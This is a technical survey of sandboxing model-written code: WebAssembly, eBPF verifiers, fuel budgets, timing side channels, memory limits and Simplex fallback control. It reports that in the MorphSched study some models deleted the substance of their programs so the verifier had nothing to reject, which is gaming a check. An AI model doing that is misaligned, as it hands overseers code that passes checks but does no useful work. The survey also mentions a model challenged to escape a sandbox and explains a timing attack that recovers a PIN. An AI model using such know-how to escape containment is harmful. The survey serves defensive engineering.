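In March 2025 Broadcom fixed three defects in its VMware products, one of them critical, and said attackers appeared to be using them already. In November 2025 the developers of runc, the program that starts most Linux containers, fixed three high-severity defects that could let a container's contents affect the host.

Ghosh found nine defects in Tracekit Box by fuzzing its code, and has fixed them all. Six were in the proxy that handles network connections. The worst could have sent a real access key to the wrong website while the signed record listed the right one. Ghosh fuzzed only his own code, not Firecracker, so the results don't measure the strength of the virtual machine. But they suggest that the code that interprets an agent's requests needs at least as much scrutiny as the virtual machine that contains the agent.

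#### How long repairs take

Wasmtime's developers found 11 of the April defects during a three-week search and released the repairs at the end of it, so none of those repairs took much more than three weeks from discovery. The critical compiler error had been present for 11 major versions before anyone noticed it.

Fixes may take even longer to reach users. Debian's *TEMP-0000000-72DB32*, a tracker entry for another Wasmtime defect from 2026, lists the newer branches of Debian as fixed and the trixie release as still vulnerable. A host that runs programs written by a model needs its own way to install such updates quickly.

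### Why the counts mislead

Wasmtime's developers published about four advisories in all of 2025 and then 12 in one day. The number rose because of a new search, not because the code had become worse. The developers had built a tool in which several AI agents looked for weaknesses in the code and tested whether each suspected one was real. The search found 11 of the 12, most in the first week and none after the second.

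A short list of published defects may only mean that nobody has looked hard for them. eBPF has attracted much attention, and *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) cites several tools that researchers built just to test it, including Buzzer and BRF. A private sandbox written last month may have no published defects because nobody outside the company has tested it.

Age and size also complicate the comparison. An older system has had more time to accumulate advisories, but also more time to fix its mistakes. Linux does thousands of jobs besides isolating programs, and a defect in a graphics driver may not affect a sandbox that cannot reach the driver.

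Vulnerability counts are also hard to compare, because sources and projects count differently. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime package* lists three advisories for 2025, while the Bytecode Alliance's statement that 12 was triple that year's total implies four. Since 2024, the Linux developers have assigned a vulnerability number to almost any repaired bug that might affect security, which produces thousands a year. A project that assigned numbers only to proven escapes would look far safer with the same code.

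GitLab's list also mixes different kinds of harm. In 2022, for example, Wasmtime could return wrong results for some divisions on ARM64 processors, an error that leaves the host safe.

A fairer measure would be the number of complete escapes found for a given amount of expert effort. By that standard, the most informative result in the April announcement may be that the search stopped finding anything new after two weeks. That is mildly encouraging, although a better tool could find more.

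### Leaks through timing

Memory checks control which addresses a program can use. They do not control what it can learn from how long something takes.

Suppose a building's host supplies a function, `check_pin(guess)`, that compares a four-digit guess with the right code, one digit at a time, and stops at the first wrong digit. A guess whose first digit is right takes slightly longer to fail. A program that can measure the difference can find each digit separately, with at most 10 guesses per digit:

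```
trying every code:            10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 guesses
finding one digit at a time:  10 + 10 + 10 + 10 =     40 guesses
```

The program never reads the memory that holds the code, and every access in its log is legal. A theorem like the heater machine's still holds because it does not cover time. CertrBPF's isolation proof does not cover time either.

Processors create timing differences on their own. They keep recently used data in a fast cache, so the speed of a later access can reveal what another program has been using. Spectre attacks can read the traces that the processor's discarded work leaves in this cache.

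A small instruction set can help by leaving out the clock. The heater machine has no instruction that reads the time, while Monty lets programs read it by default. Even without a clock, a host function may reveal the time indirectly, and someone outside may be able to time the program's replies.

The evidence favours putting the boundary in the operating system. Ross Mcilroy and colleagues at Google concluded in *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) that a programming language could not stop untrusted code from reading secrets in the same process. Chrome now puts different websites in different processes. Swivel was designed to protect compiled WebAssembly within a process, but it made the code much slower.

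Separate processes and virtual machines can still share a cache or a processor core. Firecracker's developers therefore advise operators to turn off the feature that lets one core run two programs at once. The safest precaution is to keep secrets off the machine that runs the untrusted program. Tracekit Box's placeholders come close to this by keeping keys out of the virtual machine.

### MicroPython inside WebAssembly

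Many systems combine the two kinds of boundary. Willison (2026), in *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM*, starts from what he needs in order to run plug-ins and model-written code within his own applications:

1. Users can install it with Python's ordinary package manager and need to do nothing else.
2. It limits both memory and processor time.
3. It gives access to no files, or only to files that he has chosen.
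4. All network traffic goes through a layer that he controls.
5. Programs can call host functions that he selects.
6. It is robust, well documented and actively maintained.

The first item makes a virtual machine hard to use, because his users would have to install and configure more than a Python package. He chose MicroPython, a small implementation of Python for microcontrollers, and compiled it to WebAssembly, which Wasmtime runs inside the application. The interpreter file is only 362 KB, and 78 lines of C connect it to the host functions.

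A model wrote that C code. Willison, who does not consider himself a C programmer, read it and tested it heavily. He argues that a serious flaw in it would at worst make the WebAssembly program stop with an error. That seems too optimistic, because a memory error in the C code or in MicroPython could let a hostile program call any of the supplied host functions with any arguments. WebAssembly would still block access to everything else, which is a large improvement on running the same C code directly.

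He also challenged GPT-5.5 to break out, and it had not succeeded when he wrote in June 2026. One informal attempt is weak evidence, and he does not claim otherwise. The sixth is the only one of his requirements that the package does not yet meet. He calls the package an alpha release, says he is not ready to recommend it to anyone unwilling to take a significant risk, and hopes that companies with professional security teams will build their own.

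The value of a second layer depends on which part fails first:

| What fails | Whether another layer contains it |
|---|---|
| MicroPython mishandles its memory | Yes. WebAssembly confines the damage, apart from calls to the supplied host functions |
| A program escapes from Wasmtime | Not in Willison's package, which runs inside the application. A confined process like HexaShell's would limit the damage |
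| The kernel has a defect in a system call | A virtual machine can contain it, and an interpreter can prevent the program from making that call |
| A host function allows too much | No, because every layer treats the call as permitted |
| Timing reveals a secret | Sometimes, if the secret is in another process or on another machine |

By default, a second check limits the damage from two of the April defects. According to JuliaLang's *Wasmtime* advisory, the critical error in the default compiler did not affect hosts with Wasmtime's Spectre protections on, which is the default setting. Another defect could make the engine write to the wrong address. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-35195* entry, in the default configuration the write lands in memory that Wasmtime has reserved but left unmapped. The process then stops, and the host's data stays intact.

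Two layers protect much better than one if they fail for different reasons. If each had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing that year would be 1 in 10,000. Real layers are less independent, because the same attacker may search both for flaws with the same tools, and one careless administrator can misconfigure both. For untrusted code on a server, the sensible arrangement is still an interpreter inside a confined process that holds no secrets. A virtual machine is worth adding when the programs come from strangers or a breach of the host would do serious damage.

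### A test that would decide it

Existing evidence doesn't show which boundary is better, because nobody has tested both under the same conditions. A useful experiment would give one model the same tasks and host functions in a restricted interpreter and in ordinary Python within a confined process. HexaShell's robot tasks would suit this well. If success rates barely differed, ordinary Python would lose its main advantage.

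The organisers should then test both systems in the same experiment. Each system would guard a secret, as in Pydantic's contest, and the attackers would have the same search tools, experts and number of weeks for each. The organisers would count complete escapes, record how long each repair took to reach users, and repeat the attacks with a second layer in place. They would also need to include attacks that make harmful calls to permitted functions. If most of the damage came from those calls, the choice between interpreter and operating system would matter less than the design of the host functions.

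## Whether an instruction budget bounds running time and harm

The termination proof for the heater machine establishes that the untrusted program stops, provided every host function returns. It doesn't establish that the program stops in time, which depends on how long each instruction takes, or that stopping it is safe, which depends on what the program was controlling. Engineers often expect a fuel counter to ensure all three.

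### Ways to keep the count

An interpreter goes through its main loop for every instruction, so it can subtract one unit from the budget there with little extra work. Compiled code has no such loop, so the compiler has to insert the counting code into the program. Wasmtime's developers, answering a question from Parsons (2022) in *Fuel and async execution*, said that nearly every instruction uses one unit of fuel. The program checks whether any fuel is left at the start of each function and each pass through a loop. It can therefore run past zero, but only briefly, because long-running code normally has to loop or call functions.

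Wasmtime's count is exact. In one of its tests, a loop of five instructions that repeats ten times uses 53 units: 50 for the loop, two for the instructions before it and one for the function.

A compiler can save work by subtracting fuel once for a whole straight-line block, a series of instructions with no jumps into or out of the middle. The heater program is a single block, so one subtraction of 7 can replace seven subtractions of 1. If only 3 units of fuel are left, a machine that subtracts at the start of the block traps before line 0, and the heater keeps its old setting. A machine that subtracts at the end completes all seven instructions.

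Deducting the same amount from the budget for every instruction doesn't account for how much work each one does. In WebAssembly, a single instruction can copy a large part of memory. Wasmtime therefore has a table of amounts to deduct for each byte, page or element, on top of the fixed amount for such operations. The interpreter Wasmi has its own table, which sets how many bytes a program can copy per unit of the budget. fuzing (2025), in *Fine grain control over fuel consumption*, asked Wasmtime's developers for control over the amount deducted for each instruction, and gave an example from a competing engine in which an addition uses 4 units, reading a variable uses 2 and most other instructions use 1.

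The amount of fuel an operation uses can also change between versions. In May 2026, *Test/adjust fuel consumption in bulk* (alexcrichton, 2026) changed how Wasmtime deducts fuel for bulk operations and added tests to check that oversized ones run out. Some operations still use fuel per byte in one case and per element in another. The reviewer accepted this because the project had never guaranteed what one unit of fuel means. A host that has measured how much running time a unit allows should therefore measure it again after every upgrade.

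Wasmtime can also limit a program by elapsed time instead of instruction count. The host advances a shared counter, called the epoch, at regular intervals such as once a millisecond. The compiled program compares the epoch with its deadline at the start of each function and each pass through a loop, and stops if the epoch has reached the deadline. This is faster than counting instructions because the program only reads a number that rarely changes, instead of constantly updating a count of its own.

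| Method | Where the program can stop | Same stopping point every time? | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per instruction, in an interpreter | Before any instruction | Yes | A subtraction and a test for each instruction |
| One charge per block | At the start or end of a block | Yes | A subtraction and a test for each block |
| Wasmtime's fuel | At the start of a function or loop pass | Yes | Higher than for epochs, sometimes by a factor of two to three in running time |
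| Wasmtime's epochs | At the start of a function or loop pass, once the deadline has arrived | No | About 10 per cent |

The figures for Wasmtime come from its developers. *Interrupting Wasm Execution* gives the 10 per cent, and *Struct Config* gives the factor of two to three, which applies only to some measurements. cfallin (2022) introduced the epoch method in *Add epoch-based interruption* and reported that it was about twice as fast as fuel on some workloads, especially programs with many branches. A JavaScript engine that cfallin compiled took up 54 MB without either method, 62 MB with epochs and 68 MB with fuel.

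An epoch limit can be off by up to one tick, because a program can start at any point between ticks. If the host advances the epoch once a millisecond and allows the program one tick, the program may get anywhere from almost nothing to almost a full millisecond. With a tick every 0.05 milliseconds and a limit of ten, it gets between 0.45 and 0.5 milliseconds, plus the time it takes to reach the next check.

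The stopping point also varies from run to run, so an engineer may be unable to reproduce a failure. Wasmtime's *Deterministic Wasm Execution* recommends fuel wherever runs must be repeatable. Bochkov's replay method would need fuel because it compares checksums of two runs.

### From instructions to milliseconds

Suppose a motor controller has a cycle of one millisecond and the interpreter takes between 5 and 50 nanoseconds for each instruction. These numbers are illustrative:

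```
20,000 instructions ×  5 ns = 0.1 ms
20,000 instructions × 50 ns = 1.0 ms
```

A budget of 20,000 instructions barely fits in the cycle. In the slowest case, running them all leaves no time to read the sensors or send the command to the motor.

Suppose the program calls a host function that takes 2 milliseconds. According to one of the replies to Parsons, such a call in Wasmtime uses one unit unless the function deducts more. At one unit, the call uses 1/20,000 of the program's budget but makes the program miss two deadlines.

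The remedy is to set prices by time. Let u be the longest time that one unit of fuel may represent:

```
if   every operation with price p takes at most p × u,
then a run with F units of fuel takes at most F × u
```

The proof is by addition. The operations in a run use at most F units in total, so their times add up to at most F × u. If u is 50 nanoseconds, the slow host function should count as 40,000 units. That is twice the budget, so an interpreter that deducts units before each call would not make this one.

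This condition is hard to establish. The time assumed for each operation must be its longest, not its average, and a memory access takes much longer when the data is not in the processor's cache. On an ordinary operating system, another program may also take over the processor in the middle of a run. Keel's proved time limit has the same gap.

A wall-clock deadline covers these delays, but not a host function that never returns. According to Wasmtime's documentation, neither fuel nor epochs can interrupt a program that is waiting for the host, and Monty's clock stops during such calls. The usual solution in Wasmtime is to write host functions that the host can suspend, and cancel after a timeout. Cancelling ends the wait, but a command that has already reached the motor still takes effect.

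For a real-time controller, it is probably best to use fuel for repeatability and a separate timer for the deadline. The timer should run in code that the untrusted program cannot delay.

### A test in a mobile network

*Enabling Real-Time Programmability for RAN Functions* (Esper, Freitas and colleagues, 2026) tests instruction budgets in the software of a mobile base station. Network operators want to run small programs from other companies on it, for example to detect other transmitters and keep the station off their frequencies, and these programs must respond within 10 milliseconds. Esper and colleagues compiled them to WebAssembly and ran them in Wasmtime. The program for avoiding other transmitters could call only six host functions, all for network connections.

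Their isolation test used two artificial programs that shared a processor:

1. At first, one program used about 60 per cent of the available instruction rate and the other about 20 per cent.
2. After two seconds, the second program tried to use 100 per cent. The two then competed for the processor, and both missed their targets.
3. After three seconds, the researchers turned on fuel. Each program received a fixed budget every 10 milliseconds, and the engine suspended any program that had used up its budget until the next period began. The well-behaved program returned to nearly its intended rate.

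They then measured how long the real program took to read a message, make a decision and send its answer:

| Where the program ran | Median delay | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on the machine | 105.75 microseconds | – |
| In a container | 113.63 microseconds | 7.45 per cent |
| In WebAssembly with fuel | 149.44 microseconds | 41.31 per cent |

The WebAssembly delay is about 1/67 of the limit, so the overhead hardly matters here. Esper and colleagues report that delays stayed under 10 milliseconds. They attribute the larger delay to instruction counting, but they also list finding its sources as future work. Calls between the program and the host are another possible cause.

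The results show that budgets can stop one program from taking another's processor time, but they don't show that a program will always meet its deadline. Meeting a deadline depends on the slowest response, which a median does not show. The tests also ran on a fast desktop processor with the radio signal looped straight back. Most importantly, the two experiments were separate, so nobody measured the real program's delay while another program misbehaved.

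Suspending a program can also make it late. Suppose a program uses up its budget 6 milliseconds into a 10-millisecond period and an urgent message arrives just afterwards. The program can't start on the message for another 4 milliseconds, even if the processor is idle.

### Prices that did not match the work

Ethereum has the longest public record of instruction prices. It is a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many computers, and users can submit programs that all of those computers run. Each instruction costs a set amount of gas, a unit that users pay for. As *A Survey on the Security of Blockchain Systems* (2018) explains, the prices are supposed to reflect the time, memory and other resources each instruction uses, but these are hard to measure.

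Ethereum charged far too little for `EXTCODESIZE`, an instruction that returns the size of another program. It cost only 20 units, although it could require a read from disk, and a single transaction could contain more than 50,000 of them. In 2016, attackers exploited this to slow the network. *Empirically Analyzing Ethereum's Gas Mechanism* (2019) reports that many blocks, the batches in which Ethereum processes transactions, took much longer to execute. Ethereum's developers responded by repricing several instructions.

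Gas charges for arithmetic can also fail to match running time. *An Adaptive Gas Cost Mechanism for Ethereum* (2017) timed 50 million repetitions of various instructions. Ordinary division took 10.4 seconds and signed division took 45, although Ethereum charged the same amount of gas for both. The difference came from the interpreter's code, which used up to 11 mathematical steps for signed division and up to 4 for ordinary division. Rewriting that code could change an instruction's running time while its gas charge stayed the same.

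Ethereum's developers have repeatedly adjusted prices since then. *EVM Workloads in the Wild* (2026) finds that the mix of instructions still varies over time and between Ethereum and the networks built on it. Networks that copied Ethereum's prices ended up with a mismatch between the resources they charged for and the resources programs used.

Setting an instruction budget is easier for a control system than for Ethereum, which needs one price list for many different computers. The maker of a heater can time nine instructions and two host functions on one chip. But the maker must base the budget on worst-case times, because a hostile program can consist almost entirely of the instruction that takes longest relative to the amount it deducts from the budget. If the maker set a half-millisecond budget by timing ordinary divisions, a program full of signed divisions could take about 2.2 milliseconds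 at the ratio measured in 2017.

### Memory as a second budget

*EVM Workloads in the Wild* argues for charging separately for different resources, since a single number cannot represent them all. Memory is the clearest case, because a program can run out of it long before it runs out of fuel, and memory, unlike fuel, can become available again when the program releases it.

The heater machine avoids the problem by having only 16 words of memory. A script that analyses a large file needs far more, and how much depends on how the model wrote it. In an example from *SkillEffect* (Wang and Shi, 2026), a program that loads a whole table of two million rows uses 338.6 MiB, while one that reads it a piece at a time gets the same answer with 69.5 MiB. In one of the paper's tests, a model given no information about memory limits chose the method that used more memory for all 16 tasks.

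SkillEffect replaces such a program with an equivalent one that needs less memory:

1. An untrusted component, which may be a model, proposes a replacement and an upper limit on its memory use.
2. A separate checker reads the original program and the input file. From these it rebuilds the replacement and the limit for itself, and rejects the proposal if anything differs.
3. The system reserves the memory, provided that all current reservations still fit within the machine's capacity.
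4. A small virtual machine runs the version that the checker rebuilt and writes the result to a temporary location.
5. The system publishes the result only if it passes a further check and the program stayed within its memory limit.

The limit is a sum:

```
64 MiB for the running system
+ 16 MiB for input and output
+ the program's working memory
+ space for the result
```

In tests on five kinds of task, the checker accepted all 60 valid proposals and rejected all 500 that Wang and Shi had altered. All 15 test runs then stayed within their limits of just over 80 MiB. In another test, a program sorted 750,000 log entries to find the 64 with the highest risk. It used about 772 MiB, and the operating system killed it when memory was limited to 128 MiB. The replacement kept only the 64 highest-risk entries found so far as it read the file, and used about 16 MiB.

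The limits are safe but higher than most tasks need. Four of the five kinds of task used only about 15 MiB, and the system reserved more than five times that. The fixed amounts come from measurements rather than a proof, and have to be measured again on a different platform. The checker is also unproven, and it does not yet limit the size of the programs it parses, so an enormous program could make it run out of resources.

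SkillEffect also recognises only six kinds of computation, and an expert has to write and audit the rules for each new one. Checking can also be slow. For spreadsheets, it took 41.7 seconds, about as long as the task, because the check and the task both had to read the whole file.

In Wang and Shi's comparison, a simpler alternative worked as well as SkillEffect. They gave models only the low-memory versions of a set of tools, and every valid request finished within 24 MiB. A host that controls its own tools should therefore do the same. SkillEffect is more useful when models write ordinary Python for libraries that also offer versions that use more memory.

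### When fuel runs out between two commands

For some programs, stopping early is harmless. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) runs untrusted code that checks evidence about the state of a remote computer. If the code runs out of fuel, the host rejects the request, which is the safe answer when a check is incomplete. The paper also points out that a budget for each run does not limit the number of runs, so a host needs a separate limit on repeated requests.

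A moving robot has no such safe default. Suppose a program drives it forward by setting each wheel in turn:

```
0  call set_left_speed(10)
1  call set_right_speed(10)
2  halt
```

If the robot is standing still and the fuel runs out after line 0, only the left wheel turns and the robot swings to the right. Both calls are on the permitted list, and the program accesses no memory and stops on time, so an invariant like the heater machine's still holds. A bad memory address between the two calls would have the same result, so a larger fuel budget would not solve the problem.

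Charging for the whole block in advance would prevent the fuel from running out between these two commands. It would not help if the commands were in different blocks or if the second command failed. Pausing the program, as Esper and colleagues did, only delays the second command.

#### Committing outputs at the end of a cycle

A more general remedy is for the host to store both commands, send them only after the program reaches `halt`, and discard them if the program traps. The systems of McCann and of Bergeron and Gorna work roughly this way, because their programs return a list of effects instead of performing them.

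SkillEffect's temporary location does the same for files. Wang and Shi deliberately crashed SkillEffect at six stages in each of nine runs. No crash before publication exposed any output, and every result already published remained valid.

This remedy assumes that the machine can wait until the end of the cycle for its commands, and that the program does not need the result of one command to choose the next. A program that must close a gripper and check whether it is holding something before lifting would need two cycles. The host must also deliver the commands close enough together. If the connection to the right wheel fails after the left wheel has received its command, the robot still swings round.

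#### Holding the last safe value

The host also needs a rule for what the machine does when a cycle produces no new command. The simplest rule is to repeat the command from the last cycle that finished properly.

Repeating the last command assumes that the machine and its surroundings change slowly compared with the length of the interruption. A heater at 30 per cent can usually stay there for another minute. A robot moving at half a metre a second travels half a millimetre in one missed one-millisecond cycle, but half a metre in a thousand. The host therefore needs to limit how many cycles in a row it repeats a command.

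After that, it has to put the machine into a safe state, if there is one. Stopping the wheels is usually safe for a robot on a level floor, but stopping the motors of a drone makes it fall. Repeating a command is also unsafe if the command itself was unsafe. If the last complete cycle set the heater to 90 per cent in a room at 30 degrees, holding that value makes the room hotter.

#### Handing over to a simple controller

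The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, addresses that problem as well. It combines a complex controller that nobody has to trust, a simple controller that engineers have checked thoroughly, and a switch that chooses between them. The model's program would be the complex controller.

The switch uses the complex controller's command only if the simple controller could still keep the machine safe afterwards. Take a robot heading for a wall at distance d. Let v be the highest speed it could reach during the next cycle, a its braking rate and T the length of the cycle. The simple controller does nothing but brake:

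```
Distance needed to stop:          v² / (2a)
Accept the new command only if:   d − v × T ≥ v² / (2a)
```

When the robot is moving at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 0.25 metres to stop. With a cycle of one millisecond, the switch transfers control to the simple controller when the wall is less than 0.251 metres away.

The safety argument is by induction, as for the heater machine. Suppose the robot can stop in time at the start of a cycle. If the switch accepts the command, the test guarantees that the robot can still stop in time at the end. If the switch rejects the command or receives none, the simple controller brakes, and the robot stops before the wall. This holds for every program the model could write, including one that runs out of fuel.

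Running time matters here because the robot keeps moving until the switch acts. If a slow host function delayed the switch by 100 milliseconds, the robot would need another 10 centimetres of clearance, and if the delay had no limit, no clearance would be enough. The switch and the simple controller must therefore run on their own timer and never wait for the untrusted program.

Simplex relies on the strongest assumptions about the machine. Engineers need an accurate model of how the machine moves, sensors that measure its state accurately, and a simple controller that can always recover from the states the switch allows. If a wet floor halves the braking rate, the robot needs 0.5 metres to stop and hits the wall. The model also has to include everything the robot could harm, because a calculation that covers only the wall does not protect a person who steps in front of the robot.

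In return, Simplex can stop commands that are permitted and on time but wrong. A switch that reads the thermometer would reject a command to set the heater to 90 per cent in a room at 30 degrees, and let a simple thermostat turn it off.

A backup controller does not help with an action that cannot be reversed or made safe afterwards, such as a script sending an email to the wrong customer. Wang and Shi exclude email and payments from SkillEffect for a similar reason. They write that such actions need authorisation, protection against accidental repetition, and a way either to complete the whole transaction or to compensate for a partial one.

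## What the restrictions cost in rejected programs and failed tasks

Restrictions can prevent useful work when the machine rejects a program that would have been safe, or when the model writes a worse program because of the rules. Capable models now get most of their programs accepted, and acceptance rises with model strength. But many accepted programs still don't do their job, and nobody has measured how many of those failures the restrictions cause.

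### Safe programs that people had to rewrite

Human programmers had safe programs rejected before models did. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, searched the histories of three eBPF projects, Cilium, Aya and Katran, and found 72 changes that developers had made only because the verifier had rejected a safe program.

| What the developers did | Cases |
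|---|---|
| Split or simplified a program that exceeded the verifier's limits | 27 |
| Changed the source so that the compiler would produce bytecode the verifier could follow | 22 |
| Restructured the code to help the verifier keep track of values | 15 |
| Worked around a defect in the verifier | 9 |
| Rewrote a standard function | 1 |

The cases add up to 74, probably because they include two from other projects. One of those is BMC, a cache inside the kernel that answers requests for the Memcached database. It was designed as two programs, but its developers had to split it into seven to stay within the verifier's limits, and the seven had to share information through tables.

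In a case from Cilium, the compiler copied an address as if it were a 32-bit number. The verifier then treated it as an ordinary number and rejected any access through it. The C code was correct, so the developers had to replace one line of it with assembly code that the compiler would not change.

These cases show what the extra work looks like but not how common it is, because Jia and colleagues looked only for safe programs. In a study of verifier error messages, Zheng and colleagues reproduced 235 rejections of all kinds. The program had a real mistake in 191 of them. In the other 44 (19 per cent), the source code was correct and the fault lay in the compiler's output, the machine's set-up or the verifier itself. The rejections came from public bug reports, code repositories and the kernel's own tests, so the true share could be quite different.

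Collections of working programs are also a poor guide to how often the verifier rejects safe programs, because their developers have already rewritten whatever it rejected. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) describes a change that lets the verifier recognise more branches that can never run. With the change, the verifier accepted five safe test programs that it had previously rejected. Its results were the same on all 5,563 existing test cases, including 2,229 from Cilium.

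#### Rex

Jia and colleagues' alternative, Rex, relies on a trusted compiler instead of a verifier. Developers write kernel extensions in the safe part of Rust, and the compiler enforces the language's rules. Some properties are hard to establish in advance, so Rex checks array bounds and stack use as the extension runs and uses a timer to stop it if it runs too long. If an extension fails, Rex releases any locks it holds and removes it from the kernel.

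Jia and colleagues rewrote BMC for Rex in 326 lines, compared with 513 for the original. On eight processor cores, the new version handled 1.98 million requests a second and the original 1.92 million. The run-time checks increased the time to take and release a lock from 130 to 183 nanoseconds. Jia and colleagues attribute the overall gain partly to no longer having to pass information between the pieces of a split program.

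Rex gives up some protection in return. It guards against honest mistakes rather than attacks, and it relies on the Rust compiler, which is larger than the eBPF verifier. That may be enough for programs written by a company's own engineers, but it is less protection than Hu and colleagues want for programs that may be hostile.

### Models writing schedulers

Claude Code failed twice and succeeded once when it tried to write a simple Linux scheduler without help. One failed attempt ended in pseudo-code, and the other produced a program that recorded scheduling events instead of making scheduling decisions. Neither failure came from the verifier rejecting a safe scheduler. The successful attempt took at least 15 rounds of revision.

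Zheng and colleagues responded by building SchedCP, which gives the agent measuring tools, a library of existing schedulers and a series of tests. Using Claude Opus 4, it produced a new scheduler in 2.5 minutes for $0.45. That is about a thirteenth of the unaided agent's time and cost, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differed. The scheduler was for eight batch workloads, each with 39 short tasks and one long one. It started the longest task first and reduced average delay by 20 per cent.

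SchedCP achieved its largest gains without creating a new scheduler. For compiling the Linux kernel, the agent chose and configured existing schedulers, and the job ran 1.79 times as fast as under the Linux default. Zheng and colleagues ran each case three times and report that every experiment ended with a working scheduler or configuration, but they don't report how many programs the verifier rejected first.

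Zhang and colleagues do report this for MorphSched, although only for selected cases. Their system used GPT-5.5, which wrote four files inside a project whose other parts were fixed. Each scheduler had to speed up one of four applications, running alone or next to a competing job. The average improvement over the Linux default ranged from 16.3 per cent for Sysbench, a processor benchmark, to 32.2 per cent for the database Redis. The selected cases took 69 attempts in total, or 2.87 per case:

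| Result of the attempt | Number |
|---|---|
| Did not compile or did not pass the verifier | 12 |
| Ran, but missed the performance target | 33 |
| Accepted | 24 |

The compiler and verifier accepted 57 of the 69 attempts (83 per cent), but only 24 of those 57 were good enough. The true figures are probably somewhat worse, because Zhang and colleagues chose a successful run for each case whenever they had one.

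The MorphSched paper reports that some models add redundant checks when the verifier keeps rejecting their code, which slows the scheduler down. Others delete the important part of the program so that the verifier has nothing left to reject. MorphSched therefore drops a series of failed repairs, returns to an earlier version and tells the model what not to try again. More attempts failed in two trials without this memory of failed repairs and a similar one for scheduling strategies.

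Changing the model made little difference. Qwen 3.7 Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro also beat the Linux default in all six cases that Zhang and colleagues tested, and none of the three models was best in every case.

MorphSched had mixed results against five schedulers written by people. With Redis running next to a processor-heavy job, it cut 99th-percentile latency from 10.06 to 6.40 milliseconds, but two of the five did better. With Sysbench, it beat all five in each of three cases. The handwritten schedulers had to pass the same verifier, so this comparison doesn't measure what a scheduler could achieve without it. The default Linux scheduler is ordinary kernel code that doesn't go through the verifier, and the restricted schedulers beat it because each was made for one workload.

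### Accepted programs that are still wrong

A performance target can identify a slow scheduler, but most programs need a test of correct behavior. Zheng and colleagues included such a test in their study of error messages. They gave models 75 rejected programs, each with the verifier's log, and asked for one repair of each. In *Heimdall*, Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to translate 51 working eBPF programs from C to Rust, then used a solver to check whether each translation behaved like the original.

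In the table, a correct repair passed every test, and a correct translation was one that the solver found equivalent to the original.

| Task and model | Programs | Accepted by the verifier | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair, Qwen2.5 3B | 75 | 3 | 0 |
| Repair, Qwen3.6 27B | 75 | 53 | 22 |
| Repair, GLM 5.2 | 75 | 64 | 28 |
| Translation, Gemini 3 Flash | 51 | 36 | 8 |
| Translation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 | 39 | 10 |
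| Translation, GPT-5.4 | 51 | 47 | 6 |
| Translation, Claude Opus 4.6 | 51 | 49 | 11 |

The share of programs the verifier accepts rises quickly with the strength of the model, but the share that are correct remains much lower. The verifier rejected ten of GLM 5.2's repairs, so accepting everything could have added at most ten correct ones. Another 36 repairs passed the verifier but failed a later test. The restrictions may still have indirectly caused some of those failures, since a model that deletes the code that breaks the rules can produce a program that loads but does nothing useful.

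The test for translations is also strict. Across the whole study, about 27 per cent of the equivalence failures occurred because the two versions kept their data in different kinds of storage. This difference does not necessarily make the program's decisions wrong.

Better feedback helped models repair many more of the rejected programs. Zheng and colleagues' tool bpfix shows where a program lost the information that the verifier needed. Qwen3.6 repaired 38 programs with bpfix's messages, compared with 22 with the raw log, and GLM 5.2 repaired 38 instead of 28.

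Heimdall goes further by giving the agent the result of every check, including an example input on which the two versions differ. With this help, Claude Opus 4.6 got all 51 translations past the verifier, and 50 were equivalent to the originals. The average cost per program rose from $1.23 to $3.94, and the average time from 4.6 to 23.4 minutes. The extra money and time are small for a driver or scheduler that will run for months, but substantial for a script that will run once.

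Heimdall could give such precise feedback because it had an original program to compare with. A model writing a new scheduler has no original, so somebody has to supply tests or a specification. An original may also contain bugs. Dasu and colleagues found nine in published eBPF programs that the verifier had accepted, and two of these bugs revealed secret kernel addresses.

### One host call for every tool

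In *Beyond Static Endpoints*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a restricted machine on ordinary office work. In their system, ToolPro, a model writes a short Rust program and a server compiles it to WebAssembly. The program reaches every tool through its only host function, and it must label each call READ if it only looks something up or WRITE if it changes data.

The labels make it safe to repair a program that fails halfway. Suppose a program changes a customer's order and then crashes. ToolPro repairs the program and runs it again from the beginning. When it reaches the change to the order, the server returns the result stored from the first run, so the change happens only once. If the repaired program would make a different change at that point, ToolPro stops using the program and makes the remaining calls one at a time.

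The baseline was an agent that chose each tool call separately. On three complicated tasks, such as finding a customer's order and replacing its contents, ToolPro raised accuracy from 60 to 93 per cent and cut the average time from 30.2 to 17.9 seconds. On a fourth task that involved two services, accuracy rose from 20 to 80 per cent. These are small samples. If the fourth task had five runs, the study's usual number, ToolPro succeeded four times and the baseline once.

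Most of ToolPro's overhead comes before the program starts. In a simpler ten-step task that took about 18 seconds, writing the program took the model 7.5 seconds, compiling it took 5.2, and running it in the sandbox took 2.5. When the connection to the server was fast, separate calls were slightly quicker, so ToolPro estimates which method will be faster and uses it.

Stronger models again had less trouble. On one of the complicated tasks, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded every time with no compilation failures, while the smaller Qwen3 Coder Flash succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Programs in Go were right only 40 per cent of the time on that task, compared with 80 per cent for Rust. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the less reliable tools for compiling Go to WebAssembly.

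The gains probably come from using a program rather than from the sandbox, because Patel and colleagues found a similar advantage for scripts run in an ordinary shell. ToolPro's results suggest that a model can keep much of that advantage under tight restrictions, but Liu and colleagues did not run the same programs without the restrictions. Restrictions on data can cause many more tasks to fail, as in the test where agents protected by CaMeL completed only 27.5 per cent of their tasks.

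### Choosing from a list of finished programs

The tightest restriction is to let the model write no code. In *AKTS* (Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh, 2026), people write several schedulers, and the verifier checks them all when the system loads them. After that, the model only outputs a number that selects one of them, so the verifier has no new code to reject while the system is running.

Applying a choice takes a median of 920 nanoseconds, about as long as changing an ordinary Linux setting. If the chosen number has no scheduler assigned to it, the only effect is that the system returns to its default method of choosing a processor. Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh deliberately selected such a number, and all 60,217 scheduling events that followed used the default, without a crash.

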